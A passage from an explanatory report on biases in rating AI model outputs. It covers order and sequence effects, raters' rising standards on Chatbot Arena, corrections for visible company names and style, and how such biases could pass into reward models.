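Other competitions show different patterns. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) covers 1,434 routines from finals in which the organisers drew lots for the order. Women's execution marks rose by 0.044 standard deviations per place, which puts the last of eight gymnasts about 0.3 ahead of the first, but men's marks didn't rise significantly. The later women may have performed better rather than been judged more generously. *Start order and medal outcomes* (Chen, Chen and Lu,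 2026) covers 580 appearances in men's finals, where gymnasts in the second half won significantly more medals only on the pommel horse. With six events to test, chance would produce at least one difference that large about 23% of the time. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that expert judges in televised baking contests favoured the first dish in a blind tasting.

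An evaluator therefore can't rely on a standard correction for position. Spreading each model's outputs evenly over the session is safer, because then no model benefits from coming early or late.

### Pulled towards the previous score or pushed away from it

A rater's score can also depend on the output rated just before it. In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) reported that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had performed well than when the previous gymnast had performed poorly. In experiments, they then varied how similar two gymnasts seemed, for example by giving them the same nationality or different ones. The second gymnast's score moved towards the first's when the two seemed similar and away from it when they seemed different.

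The experiments are better evidence than the Olympic scores because the gymnasts didn't compete in random order. If athletes of similar ability perform one after another, their scores will be similar even if the judges are fair. Joustra and colleagues found no relationship between successive scores when the order was random.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found the opposite pattern in 3,872 marks from two Olympics. Pairs of divers scored lower when the previous pair had dived well and higher when it had dived poorly. But each of the eight events had only eight pairs, who dived in the same order in every round, so the data contain eight random orders. Kramer also calculated correlations within each round of eight dives, which could account for part of the effect. In a series that short, successive scores have an average correlation of about −0.14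 even if judges ignore the previous dive, because when one score is above the round's average, the other seven must average below it.

People who make yes-or-no decisions often switch after a run of the same answer. One cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random streak is due to end. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this in three groups of professionals. NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) gives figures from a later version:

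- American asylum judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one.
- Loan officers in India were 8 points less likely to approve a loan after approving the last one, when their pay didn't depend on accuracy.
- Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch.

The tendency was stronger after two identical decisions in a row and weaker among experienced people. Paying loan officers for accuracy also reduced it. Among the asylum judges and loan officers, the previous decision seemed to matter, but the strength of the previous case did not. If the reversals came from a contrast between cases, an especially strong case should have hurt the next applicant more than a case that barely passed. The researchers couldn't completely rule out contrast, however.

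Suppose raters mark AI answers right or wrong, and half the answers are right. If raters are 8 points less likely to say "right" after a "right" than after a "wrong", as with the loan officers, they will say "right" 46% of the time after a "right" and 54% after a "wrong". The bias changes about 4% of their verdicts.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports that crowd workers' judgements of text can move either away from or towards their previous one. In two tasks with two possible answers, workers tended to switch. Among reasonably accurate workers, giving one answer cut the odds of giving it again by 16% in one task and 43% in the other, after the researchers controlled for the experts' answers. When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, however, their scores moved towards the previous one. For good workers, a score one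 standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.030 standard deviations. This effect was 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence session and 0.015 in the last, perhaps because workers had settled into the scale.

Mathur and colleagues also compared translations that followed a high-scoring sentence with those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap in scores was 0.18 standard deviations using one worker's scores and still 0.12 using the average of fifteen, because all fifteen had seen the same order. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the previous score if good translations happened to follow one another. The figure of 0.030 probably understates it, because the researchers measured each translation's quality by the average score from workers who had seen it in the same position.

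The explanations make different predictions about the next rating:

| What the rater does | Where the next rating moves |
|---|---|
| Starts from the last score and adjusts | Towards the last score |
| Notices how similar two outputs are | Towards the last score |
| Remembers how the same alias did earlier | Towards that alias's earlier scores |
| Notices how two outputs differ | Away from the last score |
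| Thinks a run of identical verdicts is due to end | Away from the last verdict |
| Avoids extreme scores before learning the range | Towards the middle of the scale |

### Arranging the outputs

Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each rater the outputs in a separate random order. The previous output still affects each rating, but it differs from rater to rater, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average. If all raters saw the same order, a dishonest evaluator could raise a system's scores by always placing its outputs after good ones.

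With only a few raters, a random order can be uneven by chance. For four models, the evaluator can divide raters into four equal groups and use these orders:

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model appears once in every position and immediately follows each of the others exactly once. The letters are only for the evaluator's records, since raters should see a new alias for every item.

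Randomising the order protects averages over many outputs better than it protects individual scores. If only one person rates each output, whatever came before it still influences the rating. This matters when a developer trains a reward model on single ratings.

A rater's mood and strictness cancel out in a pairwise comparison, but raters may prefer whichever output is on the left, so each model should appear there half the time. If the left-hand output wins 55% of comparisons between equally good answers, balancing the positions brings each model's win rate back to 50%. Positions should also be balanced for automated judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models changed their assessments when the researchers swapped the order of two business descriptions, and recommends randomising the order and publishing the results of such checks.

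### Harsher votes on models that never changed

Balancing the order within a session doesn't help if raters become stricter from one month to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this with 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only votes on 2,231 pairs of models that stayed the same, such as gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI published as a fixed, dated version, and open models whose files anyone can download.

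A voter chooses "both are bad" when neither answer is good enough. If the two answers have quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ in the voter's eyes, and the voter's minimum standard is $r$, this happens when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

The choice between A and B depends only on which answer seems better. If voters become stricter, $r$ rises and they reject more pairs, but they needn't change their minds about which model is stronger.

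For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. In 2024, the year with 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose for all fourteen pairs that voters had judged at least fifty times in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Relative judgments hardly changed during 2024. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share had a monthly trend of 0.00 points. Over that year's 7.4 months of data, the confidence interval allows for a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. In the same months, voters became about 14 points more likely to choose "both are bad". In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small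 set of models, and then partly recovered. The evidence that relative judgments are stable therefore comes mainly from 2024.

Better models didn't reduce the overall rate of rejection either. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

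#### Who became stricter

A change in the site's visitors could have produced the same trend, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who had used the site for at least a month. The same voter's "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared a voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a wide margin of error. The site identified voters by network address, so it may sometimes have counted several people who shared a connection as one voter.

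Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. With each passing month, new users' first recorded votes on a given pair became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". These users had no earlier recorded votes, so they must have acquired those standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots.

Seeing one strong model didn't make voters harsher in the next battle. If the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, enough to win about 64% of the time, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, which was not significant. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points. Standards therefore seem to have risen through long experience rather than by contrast with the last answers.

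#### Prompts, interfaces and hidden changes

Harder prompts are the main alternative explanation for the rise. The researchers had labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, but did not have its text. Adjusting for these labels and conversation length lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and the trend was still 1.30 on easy English prompts. It was 1.61 on prompts that many visitors repeated, but that sample was too small to rule out no trend. Harder prompts could still explain part of the rise if the labels missed important differences.

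A company could also change the hidden instructions or settings of a model whose version is fixed. To check for this, the researchers looked for models whose answers had stayed about the same length. Pairs of these models still showed a rise of 1.16 points a month. The rise also continued between changes to the site's interface, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

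### Why reputation doesn't explain the rise

The votes were blind, so voters who had lost faith in OpenAI couldn't mark down its answers for that reason unless they recognised a model's style, as some may have done. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough data to test, and each model's trend closely matched the trend for the rest. If a fall in one company's reputation had caused the rise, its models should have been affected more than others.

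Even with blind voting, people's expectations of AI in general may have changed. The researchers favor this explanation, because people who had used better models would expect more from every answer. Voters might also have become better at spotting mistakes. Either change would make them harder to please, and the votes don't distinguish between the two.

Rising standards can distort a test of whether raters revise their opinions too slowly. Suppose a company's new model is 5 points better than its old one, but raters' standards have risen by 4 points. The new model will score only 1 point higher, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that raters are slow to revise a poor opinion of the company. Rising standards can also lower the scores of an unchanged model, which the evaluator could mistake for a loss of reputation.

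### Comparing ratings from different months

Absolute ratings can be biased towards whichever model people rated first. If raters assessed company A's outputs in March and company B's equally good outputs in September, their rejection rate for B would be about 10 points higher, at the arena's rate of 1.71 points a month. A developer who pooled these labels to train a reward model would train it to score A's style higher, even though no rater favoured A. Evaluators should record the date of every rating and have raters judge competing models in the same period.

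Pairwise votes are safer, but the way a site counts "both are bad" can let the drift back in. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's own model ratings treat that vote as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes. If 64% of votes are decisive, its score is

$$0.64 \times 0.667 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.607$$

If the decisive share falls to 50%, the stronger model's score falls to 0.583. The gap between the models on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 0.43 to 0.34, although decisive votes favor the stronger model just as often. The models stay in the same order but look closer in quality.

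The researchers suggest asking raters in every comparison which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The first question would supply the ranking, and the second would track how satisfied people are.

### Re-anchoring scores with frozen references

To correct absolute ratings for drift, an evaluator can keep some unchanged models or saved outputs as references and have people rate them again in every period. If the references' scores fall, the raters have probably become stricter.

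Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this idea on the 18 models. For each model, they estimated how much stricter voters had become each month, using only pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted the estimate from the model's results. This correction reduced the average trend by about 86%, from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

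The same method works for scores. Suppose an evaluator saves a set of answers and has them rated in March and September, along with a company's latest model:

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | 70 | 64 |
| Company's latest model | 74 | 73 |

The company seems to have gone backwards by a point. But the saved answers lost 6 points without changing, so the evaluator adds 6 to the September score:

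$$73 + (70 - 64) = 79$$

By March's standard, the new model is 5 points better than the old one.

The correction widens the margin of error, because the result depends on four averages instead of two. If each average comes from 200 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 20, the estimated improvement is 5 points, plus or minus 5.5, so there may have been no improvement. With 800 ratings for each average, the margin falls to about 2.8 points. It can also fall if the same people rate both the saved answers and the new ones in each period, as in a label swap.

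Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that saved answers to fixed prompts make better references than unchanged models, because the new prompts a model answers may be harder. The evaluator should mix the saved answers in with new ones and show each to a given rater only once. The references should also resemble the outputs being tested. Drift on the arena was 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models but 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, so references of one kind could have given the wrong correction for the other.

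As AI improves, raters may eventually give every saved reference answer the lowest mark, and the references then can't be used to detect any further rise in standards. Before that happens, the evaluator should add newer references and have raters score both sets in the same period, which links the new set to the old scale.

Some evaluators will also want the uncorrected score. A company deciding whether to keep selling an old model needs to know whether customers who liked its answers a year ago now find them unacceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend publishing both scores, one based on a fixed standard and one based on the standard people apply today.

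## Correcting and reading ratings collected with names visible

An evaluator may already have thousands of ratings from people who could see which company made each output. Those ratings are still useful if the evaluator can estimate how much the names affected them.

### Adding a label term to the Bradley–Terry model

To allow for names, the evaluator gives each AI model a second score, $\ell$, alongside its strength score, $s$. The second score measures how much the model's name helps it:

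$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(s_A - s_B) + v(\ell_A - \ell_B)]}}$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the rater could see the names and 0 if not, so the label term affects only named comparisons. The evaluator fits the formula to all the votes, then ranks the models by $s$ alone. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, already accepts extra terms. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes projects that score models together with the tools or players involved.

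Suppose an incumbent wins 60% of named comparisons with a rival but only 50% of blind ones. Its log-odds of winning are 0.405 with names and zero without, so the label effect is 0.405. Arenas usually report scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds. Multiplying the label effect by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to about 70 Elo points. If this effect isn't subtracted, the incumbent will appear about 70 points stronger than an equally good rival.

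With 1,000 independent votes in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference in win rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} = 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the label effect could be anywhere from about 40 to 101 Elo points.

Automated judges have produced a gap of this size, though with the labels "human" and "AI" instead of company names. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 language models chose AI-written literary passages over human ones 49.4% of the time when the passages were unlabeled, and 64.1% of the time when the AI passages carried a false "human" label. The difference is about 0.60 in log-odds, or 105 Elo points.

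To correct absolute ratings, the evaluator subtracts the average difference that showing the model's name makes. If the same outputs from a model average 74 with its name visible and 70 without, the evaluator takes 4 points off the scores that model received with its name visible.

### Why some ratings have to be blind

If every rater saw the names, $v$ is always 1 and the votes depend only on the sum $s + \ell$. The incumbent's 60% win rate could mean that it is stronger by 0.405 and its name has no effect, or that the models are equally strong and its name adds 0.405. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, and no number of additional votes with names visible would distinguish them. A survey of each company's reputation wouldn't help either, because each model has only one reputation, and a change in the model's strength score can account for any effect of that reputation.

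The evaluator therefore needs to hide the model names for a randomly chosen subset of votes. Arena's votes on named models don't meet this condition, because visitors choose to see the names and pick the models themselves. Someone who asks for Claude and Gemini by name may have different tastes and harder prompts than someone who accepts a random pair.

If the named ratings are several months old, the evaluator should recruit new raters and show names to a randomly chosen half. Comparing new blind ratings with old named ones would mix the effect of the names with any change in the raters or their standards.

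With only one pair of models and one kind of task, the correction returns the blind result, and the named votes add nothing. They become useful when names have the same effect across many comparisons. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 named votes and 100 blind votes on each of ten tasks. The blind votes alone would measure the incumbent's win rate on one task to within about 10 percentage points. If the incumbent's name has the same effect on every task, combining both kinds of vote narrows this to about 4 points. That assumption needs checking, since a company's name may help it more on some tasks than on others.

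### When there are no blind ratings at all

Readers of someone else's evaluation often have only the ratings collected with names visible. They can't estimate from those ratings how much the names influenced raters, but they can calculate how large that influence would have to be to explain one system's entire lead over another.

| Win rate with names visible | Label effect that would explain it | On the Elo scale |
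|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 points |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 points |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 points |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 points |

An effect as large as the one in *The human-authorship halo* would more than account for a 60% win rate, but not for a 70% one. This is only a rough guide, since a company's name could affect human raters much less. Still, a 55% win rate from a test with visible names shows very little about a company's model.

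### Style control, a related correction

LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. Its style control adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, define the length difference as

$$\frac{\text{length of A} - \text{length of B}}{\text{length of A} + \text{length of B}}$$

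so that an extra 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Length had the largest effect on votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone. This lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, the version that Meta had tailored to people's preferences.

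Style control can work without a special set of votes because a model's answers vary in length and layout. The model's name is the same on every answer, so if OpenAI's name added the same bonus each time, style control would leave that bonus in the model's strength score. Style control therefore can't replace the label term.

#### Whether style is a bias or part of quality

A confounder is something that affects the votes and differs between models but isn't what the evaluator wants to measure. A model's name is a confounder in most evaluations, but style may be part of what makes an answer good. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and an answer that explains its reasoning may be longer and more accurate. Li and colleagues accept that choosing confounders is partly a matter of interpretation.

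*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

The new order looks more plausible to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from earlier beliefs and other evaluations. An evaluator who adopted style control because it put the famous model first would let reputation influence the ranking again.

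If style were only a bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't rely on people's preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven such benchmarks. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each one than the raw ranking did, though none of the differences was clearly larger than chance would produce. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 before the adjustment and 0.703 after.

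Another result fits the idea that formatting sways people who haven't read much. When people voted after a single exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning. After a longer conversation, its odds were 7% higher. However, users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different prompts or care less about layout.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and say that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the presentation but keeps the content fixed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a similar switch from statistical adjustment to experiment, in a study of how training in a response style affected certain disclosures in a model's answers. The researchers abandoned an adjustment for length because the training had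 itself shortened the answers, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect they were studying. Instead, they asked the models for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared them at each target length.

### Checkers who share a bias

Some projects have other people or models check each label before accepting it. This works badly if the checkers share the bias that made the label wrong. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method that takes a label such as "A is better" and estimates together whether it is correct and whether a shared bias is influencing the checkers. After each check, the method can accept the label, ask for another check, get a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbiter or leave it unresolved.

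Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being correct, and there is a 40% chance that checkers are biased towards a famous name it favours. These are their chances of approving it:

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 73% | 27% |
| Shared bias | 95% | 73% |

If seven of ten checkers approve, a calculation that ignores the bias gives a 99% chance that the label is correct. Allowing for the bias gives 69%, and further checks with about the same approval rate wouldn't change that. The expected approval rate is 73% both for a correct label with unbiased checkers and for a wrong label with biased ones, so repeating the check can't distinguish the two cases, but asking someone who hasn't seen the names could.

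In simulations, JABER reduced the combined penalty for checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the two hidden facts separately. Yang and colleagues also tried it on 40 factual claims, using language models as checkers and giving them potentially misleading background information. JABER finished with no wrong labels, but so did four of the seven alternatives. The version that ignored shared bias made one mistake, which is too few to show a real difference.

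JABER cost 2.67% less on these claims than the version that tracked the facts separately, and the same as a sequence of checks fixed in advance. When the researchers reduced the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than the version with separate tracking, so its advantage depends on the size of those penalties.

The strongest evidence for the underlying problem comes from LLMBar, a set of comparisons that tests automated judges against human preferences. On its hardest items, later checks supported the first judge's choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so they were almost no help in telling right choices from wrong ones. However, none of these tests used company names as the source of bias. JABER also needs an estimate of how strong a bias is, which the label term could supply for names.

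### How a label effect could reach a trained model

A reward model isn't given the names, but it can learn to reward the writing style that goes with a favoured name. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse the same process when the cause is distress among raters who work in bad conditions. Their calculation applies to any consistent shift in votes.

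Suppose names raise the incumbent's win rate from 50% to 60%, and 30% of the training votes came from people who could see them. Its overall win rate in the training data is then

$$0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.53$$

A reward model that exactly fits a 53% win rate for the incumbent would score the incumbent's answers higher by $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. Collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't reduce this gap.

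The developer next trains a model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty, $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. If that training reaches its ideal solution, the odds of producing an answer in the favoured style instead of the other one increase by a factor of

$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

The odds rise by only 13% with $\lambda = 1$ but more than triple with $\lambda = 0.1$. A small label effect can therefore become a large change in how the final model writes. The change would be smaller if the reward model couldn't easily tell the two companies' styles apart.

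In principle, the label term could prevent this. The developer would include the term when training the reward model, so that the effect of names was captured there and not in the rewards for the text. The developer would then leave the term out when scoring new answers. This again requires both named and blind votes.

#### What researchers have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a label effect in named ratings carries over to a reward model trained on them. The closest evidence is from *One Bias After Another*, in which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing style of particular language models. They measured resemblance by how likely each of ten language models was to produce a given answer, compared with the other nine. The correlation between resemblance and reward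 averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

These correlations suggest that reward models can respond to a particular model's style, which would have to be true for a label effect to spread. They don't prove that the reward models were biased, since some of the favoured styles may have belonged to better answers, or that names were the cause. Fein and colleagues reduced the effect of length with a simple correction inside the reward model, but concluded that model style was too entangled with other features to correct the same way, so preventing the bias is probably easier than removing it later.

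*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives evidence that reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, pick up patterns in their training data. The researchers changed one stylistic feature of an answer at a time and found that the models disagreed with most people in 39.4% of evaluations. They traced the models' biases to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) also cover length, formatting and flattery, so a reward model could pass them and still favour one company's style.

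There is also evidence that the choice of raters can change training labels. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. When they removed the raters who had judged similar prompts inconsistently, the majority's verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. In another data set, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

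Some of the flips may be due to chance, because removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. But the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the groups did differ. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Removing them wouldn't eliminate reputation anchoring, because someone who always favours OpenAI is perfectly consistent, and it could even increase such raters' share of the votes.

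#### How to test it

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned an audit but have no results yet. They would compare three versions of the same model from successive stages of training, using 200 prompts on distressing and neutral subjects. They would first check that their measures of style gave similar results when repeated. They expect any effect of distressed raters to appear mainly on distressing prompts. But they acknowledge that this design can't show what caused a difference, and that finding the cause would require data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

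A researcher could randomly assign raters to see or not see the names, collect votes from both groups on the same pairs of answers, and train several reward models on each group's votes. Several are necessary because two reward models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data. If the label effect in the votes is 0.405 and the reward models learn all of it, the incumbent's average lead on new answers should be about 0.4 larger under the models trained on votes cast with names visible than under the others.

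The researcher could then score answers another model wrote in the incumbent's style. A higher reward for these would show that the reward models had learned the style. The researcher could also follow Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's approach and compare tasks on which the company has a strong reputation with tasks on which it has none.

The final check should use blind votes. Developers often test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts votes they kept out of training. If those voters also saw the names, a reward model that had learned the label effect would look more accurate because of it.

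### Questions to ask of a published evaluation

Outsiders can answer some questions about an evaluation from public records. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the site publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and has logged every change to its ranking method since July 2025. Outsiders can answer other questions only if the evaluator or the company chooses to disclose the information, as with the private tests that Singh and colleagues criticised.

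The number of raters can also be misleading. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If the correlation between judgments within each group is only 0.1, the panel provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

| Question | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| Could raters see which company made each output? | Part of the winner's lead may come from its name. |
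| If names were hidden, did the evaluator ask raters to guess the source? | Raters may have recognised a model by its style. |
| If only some raters saw names, did chance decide which ones? | People who choose to see names may have different tastes or prompts. |
| Whose ratings did the evaluator leave out, and why? | Exclusions can make the groups differ before any comparison. |
| Did each model appear equally often in each position? | A model may have gained from coming first, last or on the left. |
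| Did people rate every model in the same period, or did the evaluator use frozen references? | Stricter raters can make a model look worse when it hasn't changed. |
| How many versions did the company test, and did it publish every score? | The best of several scores is partly luck. |
| Is the version that raters saw the one customers can use? | The score may belong to a version tailored to the test. |
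| Did an automated judge rate its own company's outputs? | It may have preferred its own style. |
| Does the order change when the evaluator adjusts for style? | Length or layout may have decided the result. |
| How many raters worked independently? | The margin of error may be far too narrow. |
| If the evaluator says raters were slow to change their minds, how much change did the outputs warrant? | Reasonable caution can look like reputation anchoring. |
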